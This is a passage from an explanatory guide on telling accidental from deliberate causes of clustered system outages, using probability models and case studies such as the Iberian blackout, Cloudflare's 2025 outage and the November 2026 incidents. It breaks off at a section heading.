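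The fault was still in dispute in December. L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when it moved a circuit from copper wire to fibre. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the maker of the new device, replied that the device had worked as configured and had not failed (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a contractor had inadvertently set off the ground stop while trying to solve a network problem (Chappell, 2026, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*). All three accounts describe an accident, but they suggest different repairs.

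By then, senior officials had already said what they thought had caused the whole group of outages. On 18 November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". AP's *Takeaways from Mullin's House testimony on cyber outages* (2026) reported that the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98% confident" that foreign hackers were not responsible. Outsiders had little way to check that figure, and at the end of the month the FAA was still publicly describing the root cause as under investigation.

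Deciding whether a group of failures was accidental or deliberate also doesn't settle the cause of each one. On 24 November a person familiar with the matter told the Associated Press that attackers had breached an unclassified system at the CIA. No public evidence connects the reported breach to the outages, but several accidents and an attack can happen in the same month.

The best figures on how unusual the week was come from Downdetector, a service that collects users' complaints about websites and apps. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector received nearly 6 million US reports in the seven days to 16 November, the highest weekly total in a year. Yet Downdetector counted only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Both figures can be right because one very large outage can produce more complaints than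 several smaller ones. Microsoft's email has an enormous number of users, for example, while nobody outside the NSA would notice if its internal network went down.

### Did hurried patching connect them?

Some officials and executives thought the outages had something in common. In October, researchers using AI had found serious security holes in PHP, a language that runs a large share of the world's websites, and organisations hurried to install patches. Clayton told Fox News that some systems had not come back up after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reported that Brian Moynihan, the bank's CEO, similarly blamed recent bank glitches on security upgrades that banks were making in real time to keep up with AI.

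If this is right, the outages shared only a reason for making risky changes quickly, not a component or an attacker. Clayton could then call them separate and blame patches for one of them without contradiction.

But the evidence for patching is uneven. The NSA is the only organisation in the table for which a named official directly blamed patching. Moynihan runs a different bank from JPMorgan Chase, which didn't say whether its bug came with a patch. Apple's update may have been a security patch, but the company gave no details. Microsoft's defect had been dormant since July, well before the PHP alert. The FAA's contractor was replacing old copper lines.

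Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, therefore goes well beyond what was known. Patching probably explains the NSA's outage and perhaps some of the banks' troubles, but it doesn't explain the whole week's incidents well.

An investigator could test this idea with the organisations' change records, checking what change preceded each outage, whether it was a security patch, and whether staff had shortened the usual tests to install it sooner. If patching was the link, hurried patches should be much more common before the outages than in an ordinary week at the same organisations.

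### How surprising is a bad week?

Without those records, anyone can at least check whether the cluster is too tight for chance. Suppose major outages happen independently and at a steady average rate of five every 30 days. The average for a week is then 5 × 7/30, or 1.17. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, gives the probability of exactly *k* outages in a week as

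e^(−1.17) × 1.17^*k* / *k*!

That gives probabilities of about 31% for no major outages in a week, 36% for one and 21% for two. These add up to about 89%, so the probability of three or more is about 11%. The chance of going 52 weeks without a week like that is 0.887^52, or about 0.2%. A year therefore almost certainly has at least one week with three or more major outages, and the average is about six such weeks.

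So even if all three of Downdetector's major outages fell in the same week, that week was not unusual. The calculation only works if the same definition of a major outage applies to the bad week and to the ordinary ones. Counting all seven organisations in the table would put the probability of seven or more in a week at only about 1 in 4,700, but that compares incidents reporters gathered during a week of intense public interest with an average based on Downdetector's narrower definition.

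The formula's assumptions are also doubtful. Outages are not independent when several companies rent the same cloud, and their rate varies because engineers make more changes after an urgent security alert and fewer over a holiday. Both effects make clusters more common than the formula predicts. The choice of which week to test is also biased, because people ask for the odds only after a week with many outages. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Walker that people generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies.

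None of this can rule out a link between the outages. If one attacker had caused all three, the count would still be three, which is unremarkable by this test. The typical figure of five may itself include outages that shared a cause.

Counts are more useful for testing a link that would change the rate. Suppose hurried patching had doubled the rate of major outages. The probability of three or more in a week would rise from 11% to 41%, so the bad week is slight evidence for the idea. The month's count is stronger evidence against it, because the probability of three or fewer outages in 30 days is about 27% at the usual rate but only 1% at double the rate. This is fairly good evidence that patching had not doubled major outages throughout the month, although the total could still hide a rise in the final week.

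### Why two backups can fail together

The same mistake about independence can make a joint failure look like an attack. Suppose a service has two backups, and each has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, the probability that both fail on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is about once in 2,700 years. An operator who assumes independence and loses both on one morning may conclude that somebody attacked them.

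Reliability engineers in the nuclear industry developed a simple correction in the 1970s, the beta-factor model. It divides each backup's failures into those that affect it alone and those from a common cause, which disable both. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the common-cause fraction. If *Q* is the probability that one backup fails, then

P(both fail) ≈ β*Q* + ((1 − β)*Q*)²

With β at 5%, the first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005, and the second is 0.00095², or about 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, roughly 50 times the figure for independent backups. The operator should expect to lose both about once every 54 years.

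The first term also makes up about 98% of the total. So when both backups fail on the same day, a common cause is far more likely than two unrelated faults, even though only one failure in twenty has a common cause. The operator in the example was right to suspect a connection but shouldn't have assumed that it had to be an attack.

Adding more backups of the same kind hardly helps. A third would cut the risk to one in a billion if all three were independent, but in the beta-factor model the common cause disables all three, so the risk stays at about one in 20,000. Reducing β, the share of failures that have a common cause, helps much more, for example by buying the backups from different suppliers or updating them on different days.

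β is hard to estimate. For hardware, engineers often assume roughly 1% to 10%, based on records of past failures. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems, and two assistants that use the same model may share most of their serious failures. At a β of 50%, losing both is about 500 times as likely as independence implies. Estimates based on accident records also understate the risk from a deliberate attack.

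### Compare the systems that failed with those that kept working

The beta-factor model gives investigators a reason to look for a common cause but doesn't identify it. To find it, they can compare the systems that failed with those that didn't, as an epidemiologist would compare the guests at a wedding where half of them fell ill. The epidemiologist asks both the sick and the healthy guests what they ate, because a dish that everybody ate is less likely to be the cause.

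Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI customer-service assistant are running, split between two companies' clouds, and 386 of them fail one morning.

| Group | Copies | Failed | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version A | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Model version B | 400 | 380 | 95% |
| First cloud | 500 | 193 | 38.6% |
| Second cloud | 500 | 193 | 38.6% |

If the version made no difference, about 154 of the copies on version B (38.6%) would have failed. 380 did, so the version is the lead to follow. The two clouds lost exactly the same share of copies, so a fault in just one of them is an unlikely cause.

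Investigators should first examine the 20 copies that ran version B and survived, because whatever protected them may identify the trigger. If 18 of the 20 had web search switched off, compared with only 4 of the 380 that failed, the trigger probably came through web search, perhaps as a page that version B could not handle. If the survivors were merely idle that morning, investigators would learn much less from them. The inventory could also be wrong about which version the survivors were running, but investigators can confirm the version from the fingerprints of the loaded weights.

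The six failures on version A may be a distraction. If 1% of copies fail on an ordinary day, six out of 600 is the expected number, and investigators can set them aside. If the ordinary rate is 1 in 10,000, the expected number is 0.06, and the six failures need an explanation of their own.

A strong pattern can still be misleading. If the operator gave version B to its busiest customers first, heavy traffic might be the cause, so investigators should compare copies of A and B that were equally busy. They should also take into account how many attributes they check, because among 200 irrelevant ones, about ten will pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A good way to confirm the lead is to replay the failure on preserved copies of both versions, since only B should fail if the version is the cause.

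Comparing the failed systems may also reveal their shared weakness but not what triggered the failure. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said of the ground stop that the FAA's newly installed routers had stayed up while Cisco equipment from 2001 was overwhelmed (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*). By his account, the failed machines had their age in common, but the flood of traffic came from the switchover in El Dorado, where the router was new. Investigators found the source by following the traffic, and comparing old and new machines would not have revealed it. The FAA then switched off the function involved on about 60 similar routers.

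If every system has failed, investigators have no working systems to compare with the failed ones. They can instead compare the fleet with itself an hour earlier and list everything that changed, or look for another operator that uses some of the same components and had no trouble.

### What the order of failures shows

The order of the failures helps distinguish a common cause from a cascade. Failures with a common cause tend to happen at almost the same moment, or in the order the cause reached each system. In a cascade, the failures follow the connections between systems, and each system usually shows signs of strain before it fails.

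Suppose four data centres each handle 80 requests a second and can manage at most 100. One fails and its traffic moves to the other three, which must then handle about 107 each. They overload and fail within minutes. If a faulty update had reached all four, they could have failed while still handling 80 requests a second. The load just before each failure is therefore better evidence for distinguishing the two cases than the times alone. If each centre could manage 120 requests a second, the extra traffic should not have brought down the other three, so their failure would need another explanation.

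Failure times alone can't always distinguish a cascade from failures with a shared cause. If an operator installs a faulty update on one data centre every ten minutes, the centres will fail one after another, much as in a cascade. Investigators can check whether the order of failures matches the update schedule or the movement of traffic. A fast cascade can be over in less time than the error in the machines' clocks, so the failures appear simultaneous.

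Microsoft's outage involved both a shared defect and a cascade. All the gateway servers with the email service's special configuration had the same defect, and when some stopped responding, the system automatically redistributed their traffic. Kelly (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage*, reported that a Microsoft executive called it a "cascading failure". That accurately describes how the trouble spread, but according to Microsoft, that day's combination of traffic and maintenance would not have caused a disruption without the shared defect. An investigator who examined only the first server to fail would have left the defect in the others.

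AI agents can also pass on mistakes without any overload. If one agent writes a wrong price in a shared document, agents that read it afterwards may place bad orders, while those that read it earlier do not. In the logs, each bad order should come after its agent read the wrong price. Correcting the document should stop this cascade, but adding computing capacity would not.

### A hidden shared element: the missile-warning links of 1961

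Shared elements are hardest to find when the plans show the systems as separate. On 24 November 1961, the headquarters of the US Strategic Air Command in Nebraska lost contact with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Its lines to the air-defence headquarters in Colorado, which also received the radar's warnings, failed at the same time.

The routes were supposed to be independent, so to the officers on duty the loss could mean either a Soviet attack or several unrelated breakdowns at once, which seemed almost impossible. They put bomber crews on alert across the country. The alarm eased when they made radio contact with a bomber flying near Thule, whose crew reported that the base was still there. The command later traced the failure to a single relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had cut all the lines.

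The officers' reasoning was sound if the routes were separate, but the danger came from a diagram that omitted the relay station. In the beta-factor model, they were treating β as zero. The bomber gave them an independent check because its radio did not depend on the same station.

AI products can have relay stations of this kind too. Two hospitals might buy assistants from different companies that use different models, yet have every answer pass through the same outside content filter. The hospitals' contracts would probably not mention the filter. To find it, an investigator has to list each product's suppliers and those suppliers' suppliers, and trace the route a request actually takes. Operators should do this before anything fails, since a supplier may be slow to answer questions during an outage. They can also switch off one component during a planned exercise and see what else stops.

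Once investigators find what the failed systems share, they know where to look, but they still don't know whether anyone meant harm. The motor in Colorado could have overheated because of a worn bearing or because somebody tampered with it, and the lines would have gone dead the same way in either case.

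## Check for natural causes

Natural causes are usually the quickest of the five explanations to check, because people outside the failed organisation often record them. For example, a power company logs when a substation fails, and satellites measure solar storms. Comparing those records with the failure times may take an hour, while proving sabotage by an insider can take months.

Each natural cause also tends to leave its own trace in the failed systems.

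| Natural cause | Trace in the failed systems | Outside record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Machines switch to batteries, then stop; logs end abruptly | The utility's outage log; neighbours on the same supply |
| Cooling loss | Temperatures climb for minutes, chips slow down, then machines shut down | Weather records; separate thermometers in the building |
| Network loss | Machines keep running and logging, but their messages stop arriving | Fault records from the cable or mobile operator; its other customers |
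| Radiation | A wrong value in one chip, usually gone after a restart | Radiation monitors on satellites and on the ground |
| A processor that silently miscalculates | Wrong answers from the same chip, with no error message | The same calculation on another chip |
| An unusual situation in the world | Healthy hardware, and similar mistakes by many models on similar inputs | Witnesses; other companies' systems |

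A single natural event can make systems from different suppliers fail at the same time. On 19 July 2022, when temperatures in England passed 40°C for the first time, cooling failed at a Google data centre and an Oracle data centre in London. Without checking the weather, an investigator could have mistaken these failures for a coordinated attack.

### Sensors, timing and reproduction

Suppose 60 delivery robots stop in one city at 14:10, and their operator suspects a mobile-phone mast lost power. The robots' "no network" messages are weak evidence, because a bug or an intruder in their software could produce the same messages. Investigators need a reading that did not pass through that software, such as the mast owner's power log.

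A suspected natural cause also has to fit the time and place of the failures. If the mast has a two-hour battery and its mains power failed at 12:10, the robots should have lost contact at about 14:10, as they did. If the mains failed at 14:09, the battery should have kept the mast running, so the power cut alone can't explain the stoppage. And if 15 of the robots were using masts that never lost power, something else stopped those 15.

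The investigators can then try to reproduce the failure by cutting a preserved robot's network connection on a test track. If the robot keeps driving normally, the explanation is probably wrong. If it stops, they know that losing contact can stop a robot, but they still need the power log and the timing to show that this happened at 14:10.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Because the outage was so widespread, people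 could identify the trigger without Waymo's logs.

The logs were needed to explain why the cars stopped. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes requests confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some waited in traffic for a response.

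A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2. If a power cut raises incoming requests to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by 5 a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request waits half an hour. As in Wuhan, tests on a single car would tend to miss the problem.

The power cut was a common cause, and the overloaded confirmation system turned it into a cascade. Stanford CIS pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets could depend on which car moved first. Waymo's explanation is plausible and fits what people saw, but it comes from the company whose cars failed, and Waymo gave no figures for how many cars stopped or how long they waited.

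The situation was also unusual for the cars, which had met dark traffic lights before but not across a third of the city at once. An unusual situation can also cause models with no connection to one another to fail at the same time. In early 2020, the pandemic changed what people bought almost overnight, and forecasting models at many unrelated companies became inaccurate because they had been trained on ordinary shopping.

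Investigators can test this explanation by running a preserved copy of the model on the recorded inputs, then on inputs from an ordinary week. If only the unusual inputs cause mistakes, the hardware is probably fine. They still have to check that the inputs were real, because an attacker could have invented them. If the inputs included a sudden rush of orders, for example, investigators could check the warehouse's stock to see whether the goods had left the shelves.

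### Radiation and the A320

A computer stores numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. In eight bits, the number 5 is 00000101. If a fast particle from space hits the chip and flips the first bit, the number becomes 10000101, which is 133. Engineers call this a single-event upset. Many chips store extra bits that let them detect and correct such errors, but some computer parts lack this protection.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly lost altitude and diverted to Tampa, Florida, with 15 reported injuries. An investigation found that radiation might have corrupted flight-control data, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025). In the worst case, the fault could have moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft up or down, hard enough to overstress the airframe.

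Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) asked airlines to take immediate precautions, and the EU's aviation safety agency made them compulsory. The precautions covered about 6,000 jets, Tom's Hardware reported, and mostly meant returning a flight-control computer to an earlier software version.

The evidence for radiation was weaker than the size of the response might suggest. Airbus wrote only that intense solar radiation "may corrupt" critical data, and it was still investigating exactly how the failure happened. A working paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, stated more firmly that the root cause was a weakness in the computer's software and hardware when exposed to solar flares and cosmic radiation. But Clive Dyer, a radiation specialist at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation had been unremarkable that day. He thought a cosmic ray from outside the solar system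 was more likely.

Outside sensors can rule out a solar storm, but they can't show that a single particle hit a particular chip. Laboratories can put the same computer in a particle beam to test whether an upset causes the failure. If it does, the test demonstrates the weakness but doesn't prove what happened over Florida. Airbus was right not to wait for certainty, because the weakness was worth fixing whichever kind of particle was responsible.

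Thousands of aircraft shared the weakness, but only one had the reported accident. Radiation is generally a poor explanation for many machines failing in the same minute. Suppose each machine in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful upset on a given day. The fleet would then average one every ten days. A solar storm that made upsets 100 times as common would raise this to 10 a day, or about one every two and a half hours.

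### Processors that silently miscalculate

Some processors give wrong answers without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. It usually comes from tiny manufacturing defects or wear. In 2021, engineers at Meta described a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1⁵² right. A program used this kind of calculation to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and lost their data.

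*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), a study of more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud, found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 had such faults, which would mean about 36 in a fleet of 100,000. Google's engineers had earlier reported a few faulty cores (the parts of a processor that do the calculations) per several thousand machines. AI chips have the problem too. When Meta trained the Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 of them, it attributed 6 of the 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days to silent data corruption.

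Thirty-six bad processors scattered through a fleet would not normally fail together. But one of them can cause a mass failure if it produces something that all the other machines use. For instance, if it miscalculates while preparing a model's weights, every machine that loads those weights gets the same errors, much as if someone had tampered with the file.

A good test for a faulty chip is to repeat the step on several other processors. If they all agree and the original chip keeps giving a different answer, the original chip is almost certainly at fault. A single correct answer from the suspect chip does not rule out a fault, because the Alibaba study found that some faults appeared far more often at higher temperatures. Investigators should keep the chip and test it under the conditions of the failure.

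### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A much better documented case is a power grid failure, although it didn't involve AI. Mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. For an AI service in Madrid that went down as a result, the blackout was a natural cause in the sense used here. The grid's investigators had to find out why the power had failed and whether someone had caused it deliberately.

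The problem was voltage, which has to stay within limits. Lightly loaded power lines tend to raise it. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can lower it by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work. If the voltage gets too high, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment.

The timeline below combines La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025) with the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

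| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 April, about 20:00 | One of ten power stations scheduled to control voltage the next day drops out, and the operator does not replace it for the middle of the day |
| 28 April, 12:03 and 12:19 | Power swings back and forth across the grid; the operator calms the swings, but its measures also raise the voltage |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
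| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:30 | The collapse is complete |

The three losses add up to 2,010 megawatts in 20 seconds. Some of the disconnected plants had been holding the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and caused further plants to disconnect. The grid's automatic defence cut off customers, which helps when there is too little power. On 28 April it may have pushed the voltage even higher, because it lightened the load on the lines.

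### How Spain looked for a cyberattack

People offered explanations long before they had evidence. Prime minister Pedro Sánchez ruled nothing out that afternoon. News agencies blamed a "rare atmospheric phenomenon", citing the Portuguese grid operator, which later denied making the statement. The weather had been fair, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025).

The next day Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, provisionally ruled out a cyberattack, human error and the weather, though Sánchez still had not ruled out an attack (Ara's *Red Eléctrica rules out a cyberattack as the cause* (2025)). The operator was right about the attack, but it could not have ruled out its own error within a day. The government's report later listed scheduling too little voltage control as one possible reason for the shortage.

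Also on 29 April, José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's national court, opened a case into possible cyberterrorism. His order (Audiencia Nacional, 2025) cited the sudden loss of 15 gigawatts, the appeal of power grids to terrorists and an earlier attack on Ukrainian power companies. These were good reasons to investigate, but not evidence of an attack on Spain. Calama gave the national cryptology centre, Red Eléctrica and the police ten days to report.

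The government set up its own committee and split the work between a group on the electricity system and a group on cybersecurity. This let the security group look for an intruder without waiting for the engineers to explain the voltage. The security group had more than 75 people in six teams, who examined Red Eléctrica, the control centres of other companies and the power plants those centres ran.

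According to the Government of Spain's report, the teams collected about 133 gigabytes of data covering the seven days before the collapse. They prioritised the last 15 minutes, then the rest of that day, then the day before. They looked for unauthorised log-ins, malicious software, unexplained commands and signs of an intruder moving from office computers to the systems that run equipment. They also studied the methods of known attacks on power grids in other countries and watched online forums for a credible claim of responsibility.

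The group found no sign of an attack in the organisations it examined, though it did find security weaknesses, including weak log-in checks and incomplete logs on some systems. Its finding of no attack signs is strong for the main control centres but weaker for the many small plants. A seven-day window could also miss an intruder who broke in months earlier and left little trace that week.

Calama closed the case on 12 January 2026, finding not even minimal signs of terrorist sabotage (Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026)). El Cronista reported that the police had gone through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica, and that none mentioned an intrusion. Four cybersecurity bodies also told the judge they had found no attack, but all four had members on the government's committee, so their reports were not fully independent of it.

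The physical evidence mattered at least as much as the clean logs. Instruments showed the voltage rising before the mass disconnections, and high voltage makes power plants disconnect even without an attack. A search that finds no sign of an attack is much more convincing when something else explains the damage.

### The European panel and its missing data

Red Eléctrica's parent company blamed power plants for failing to control the voltage, while the electricity companies blamed Red Eléctrica's planning. European rules require an expert panel for a blackout this large. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists the panel's 49 members, who came from grid operators, regulators and regional coordination centres. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which the blackout had not affected, led the work.

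The panel included Red Eléctrica, so it was not wholly independent. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Spanish electricity companies objected. ENTSO-E's chair, Damián Cortinas, replied that the panel needed the operator's expertise and that its wide membership kept any one company from having undue influence. The objection was reasonable, but few outsiders know a national grid well enough to reconstruct its collapse, so having unaffected operators lead the panel was a sensible compromise.

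The panel published the sequence of events in October 2025 and the causes in March 2026, so it had to establish what happened before debating why.

Some of the evidence was missing. Eight companies refused to let Red Eléctrica pass on their data, according to Ebre Digital. The final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), says the panel could not determine why some generators had disconnected before the blackout, because their owners said they had no fault recordings. Many clocks also disagreed too much to show the order of the fastest events.

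José Luis Domínguez-García, a power-systems researcher, told Science Media Centre Spain in *Final blackout report by European operators* that the panel used simulations where data was missing. A simulation can show that an explanation is physically possible, but it can't replace a recording of what a particular generator did. The missing recordings also make it harder to rule out an attack, since interference with one of the first generators to disconnect would have left its clearest trace in them.

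The panel found no single root cause. Its final report describes several problems that combined:

- Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, against 420 in Portugal, which left less room before plants disconnected.
- Some conventional power stations did not control voltage as well as the rules required.
- Wind and solar plants ran in a fixed mode that did not respond to changes in voltage.
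- Staff had to switch shunt reactors by hand, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.
- Many plants had protection settings that didn't match the rules or the grid's needs, so some may have disconnected too early.

None of these is a natural cause, and most are design flaws in equipment, settings or rules. The panel left legal responsibility to national authorities. A year after the blackout, the known technical reports all pointed to voltage rather than a cyberattack, according to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A* (2026). Their agreement is reassuring, though the reports drew on much of the same data.

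### The separate security inquiry of 2003

The Blaster worm was a more tempting suspect for investigators of the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people. The worm, a program that spreads by itself between Windows computers, had begun infecting machines a few days earlier. Officials said in less than an hour that terrorism was not involved, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Blackout and the Question of Homeland Security* (2003) noted, although the technical reports were still months away.

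As in Spain, the US–Canadian task force had a separate security group investigate whether there had been an attack. The group considered the worm and a claim of responsibility in al-Qaeda's name, and found support for neither. The interim report that November said the analysis so far "provides no evidence that malicious actors are responsible for, or contributed to, the outage" (Information Security News).

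At FirstEnergy, the Ohio power company where the blackout began, the computer that ran the control room's alarms failed, along with its backup and several remote consoles. Schneier (2003), in *Blaster and the Great Blackout*, thought this series of failures looked like the work of a worm. His suspicion was reasonable, but the main computer and its backup ran the same alarm program. When the main computer failed, the backup took over its stalled work and failed 13 minutes later.

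The alarm program ran on Unix, which Blaster could not infect. Engineers at General Electric, its supplier, eventually found a bug that appeared only when two parts of the program tried to change the same data at the same moment. They reproduced the failure by slowing the program down while feeding it alarms. This was much better evidence against the worm than finding no trace of it, because it showed how the computers could have failed without one.

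The blackout's physical trigger was contact between three major Ohio power lines and trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. Power lines heat up and sag as they carry more current, and that afternoon these sagged far enough to touch the branches. A tree-trimming crew saw one of the contacts, so investigators had a witness to its time and place. With no alarms, the operators didn't realise what was happening in time to contain it. The final report, in April 2004, blamed institutional, human and computer failures rather than the worm, according to *MSBlast Not to Blame for Blackout, Report Says* (2004).

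### When the physical evidence is real but the cause is not natural

An attacker can also create a real physical disturbance. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a diesel generator with a computer program that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. An intruder who gets into a data centre's building controls could switch off the cooling. Every thermometer would correctly show the machines overheating, and a laboratory could reproduce the shutdown with a heater. Investigators would have to find out why the cooling stopped by checking who sent the command and whether the pumps had a mechanical fault.

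An attack that imitates a natural cause is easier to catch if investigators have a separate sensor. For example, an intruder might feed false temperature readings to the management software so that it shuts down healthy machines. A cheap thermometer that isn't connected to the network would still show the room's normal temperature.

An attacker might wait for a real storm and strike during it, in which case the outside records and the timing would both fit a natural cause. The systems that survived are then especially useful for comparison. If the storm cut power to 40 sites with similar equipment and only 6 failed to restart, investigators should look for what else those 6 had in common, which might be an intruder or an old batch of batteries.

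Even when the trigger is natural, the weakness that let it cause harm still needs fixing. Nobody blamed Waymo for the substation fire, but the company still changed its software to give its cars information about regional power cuts and help them cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively.

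## Check for design flaws and faulty changes

When no power cut, storm or other natural event matches the failure times, investigators usually look next at what people changed. Most organisations that gave a specific cause for their outages in November 2026 named an update, an upgrade or maintenance work.

Investigators compare the timing of every change with that of the first failures, undo the suspect changes one at a time, replay the recorded inputs, and then reproduce the failure on an isolated copy of the system.

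### What each step proves

The list of changes has to include settings, access permissions, data files, system prompts, model versions and suppliers' updates as well as new code, because any of these can break a service. A change made after the first failure can't have caused it, so timing is useful for ruling changes out, but it is much less useful for finding the cause. If a company makes 200 changes a day, about three of them (200 × 23/1,440) will fall in any 23-minute period on average, so a change shortly before a failure may be a coincidence.

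Investigators also need the time of the first failure, which may be well before the first alarm. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in services that use several AI suppliers, found that the most dangerous faults are overwhelmingly silent, with the server reporting success while returning a corrupted answer. If wrong answers began at 9:00 and an alarm sounded at 11:00, a harmless change made at 10:00 will look like the cause.

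Next, the operator copies the evidence that undoing a suspect change would erase, then rolls the change back. If the failure stops, the change probably contributed to it. But a rollback usually also restarts the machines, and a restart alone can clear a full memory or a stuck queue. To check whether the restart alone was enough, the operator can restart a few machines without undoing the change.

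Engineers should undo changes separately because the pattern of results is informative. Suppose two changes, A and B, went out on the same morning.

| Undo only A | Undo only B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Failure stops | Failure continues | A caused it |
| Failure stops | Failure stops | The failure needed both changes |
| Failure shrinks | Failure shrinks | Each change causes a fault of its own |

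Testing 64 changes one at a time could take 64 trials. If only one is at fault, engineers can find it in six by undoing the latest 32, checking whether the failure stops, and continuing to halve the remaining candidates. This method can mislead them when there are several faults.

In a replay, investigators run the recorded inputs through both the failed version and the one before it. If only the failed version goes wrong, the change between the two contributed to the failure. If both go wrong, the flaw is older than the change, and they should ask what was unusual about the inputs.

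If an isolated copy of the system fails in the same way, with no intruder and no outside traffic, the flaw can cause the failure without an attack. Investigators still have to confirm from the logs that the same conditions existed when the original system failed. If the copy doesn't fail, the flaw could still be the cause, because the copy may lack whatever triggered the original failure.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

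Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025, much of that traffic stopped for about three hours. The outage began with a file that feeds a machine-learning model. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day.

The model estimates how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. It uses a list of traits called features, which Cloudflare keeps in a file. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare then sent it to every machine in its network.

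At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see descriptions of some extra tables. The query that built the file didn't specify which database it wanted, so it began to return duplicate entries. The file normally held about 60 features, and the software that read it allowed at most 200. The new file went over the limit, and the software crashed. Customers' traffic showed its first errors at 11:28. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubling in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.)

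The permissions change was the trigger, and the weakness was software that crashed when a file was too long. A search limited to changes in the traffic software would have missed the trigger, since the engineers had altered a database. It would instead have found that Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of that software, which didn't cause the outage. The bad file affected both versions. On the new one, visitors got error pages. On the old one there were no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

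Cloudflare's team at first suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a target with traffic, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again, which is unusual for an internal error. This happened because engineers were updating the database in stages. The query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good file if it didn't, so the network might receive either one every five minutes. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes how the same test could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

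Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs entirely on other companies' equipment, so some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. Staff were already worried about a recent series of very large attacks from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices.

It was reasonable to suspect an attack, but the timing of the failures was a better clue to the real cause. A job that runs every five minutes can only cause changes at that interval, while an attacker could strike at any interval. Cloudflare later called the status page's failure a coincidence but didn't explain it.

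Engineers spent the first hour and a half investigating high traffic and errors in a storage service. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making new files and successfully tested an old one. By 14:30 they had sent the old file to the whole network, and most traffic was flowing again. The crash message also matched the line of code that enforced the limit of 200.

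Outside measurements also suggested that the cause was not a flood of traffic. ThousandEyes found no unusual delay or data loss on the routes to Cloudflare, while Cloudflare's servers were returning errors, mostly for websites that used bot management. A very large flood would normally have congested the routes, and there is no obvious reason it would have affected mostly those websites.

After the good file was in place, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed Cloudflare's control panel from 14:40 to 15:30. Some trouble after a rollback therefore doesn't prove that engineers undid the wrong change.

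### Overlapping faults in Claude

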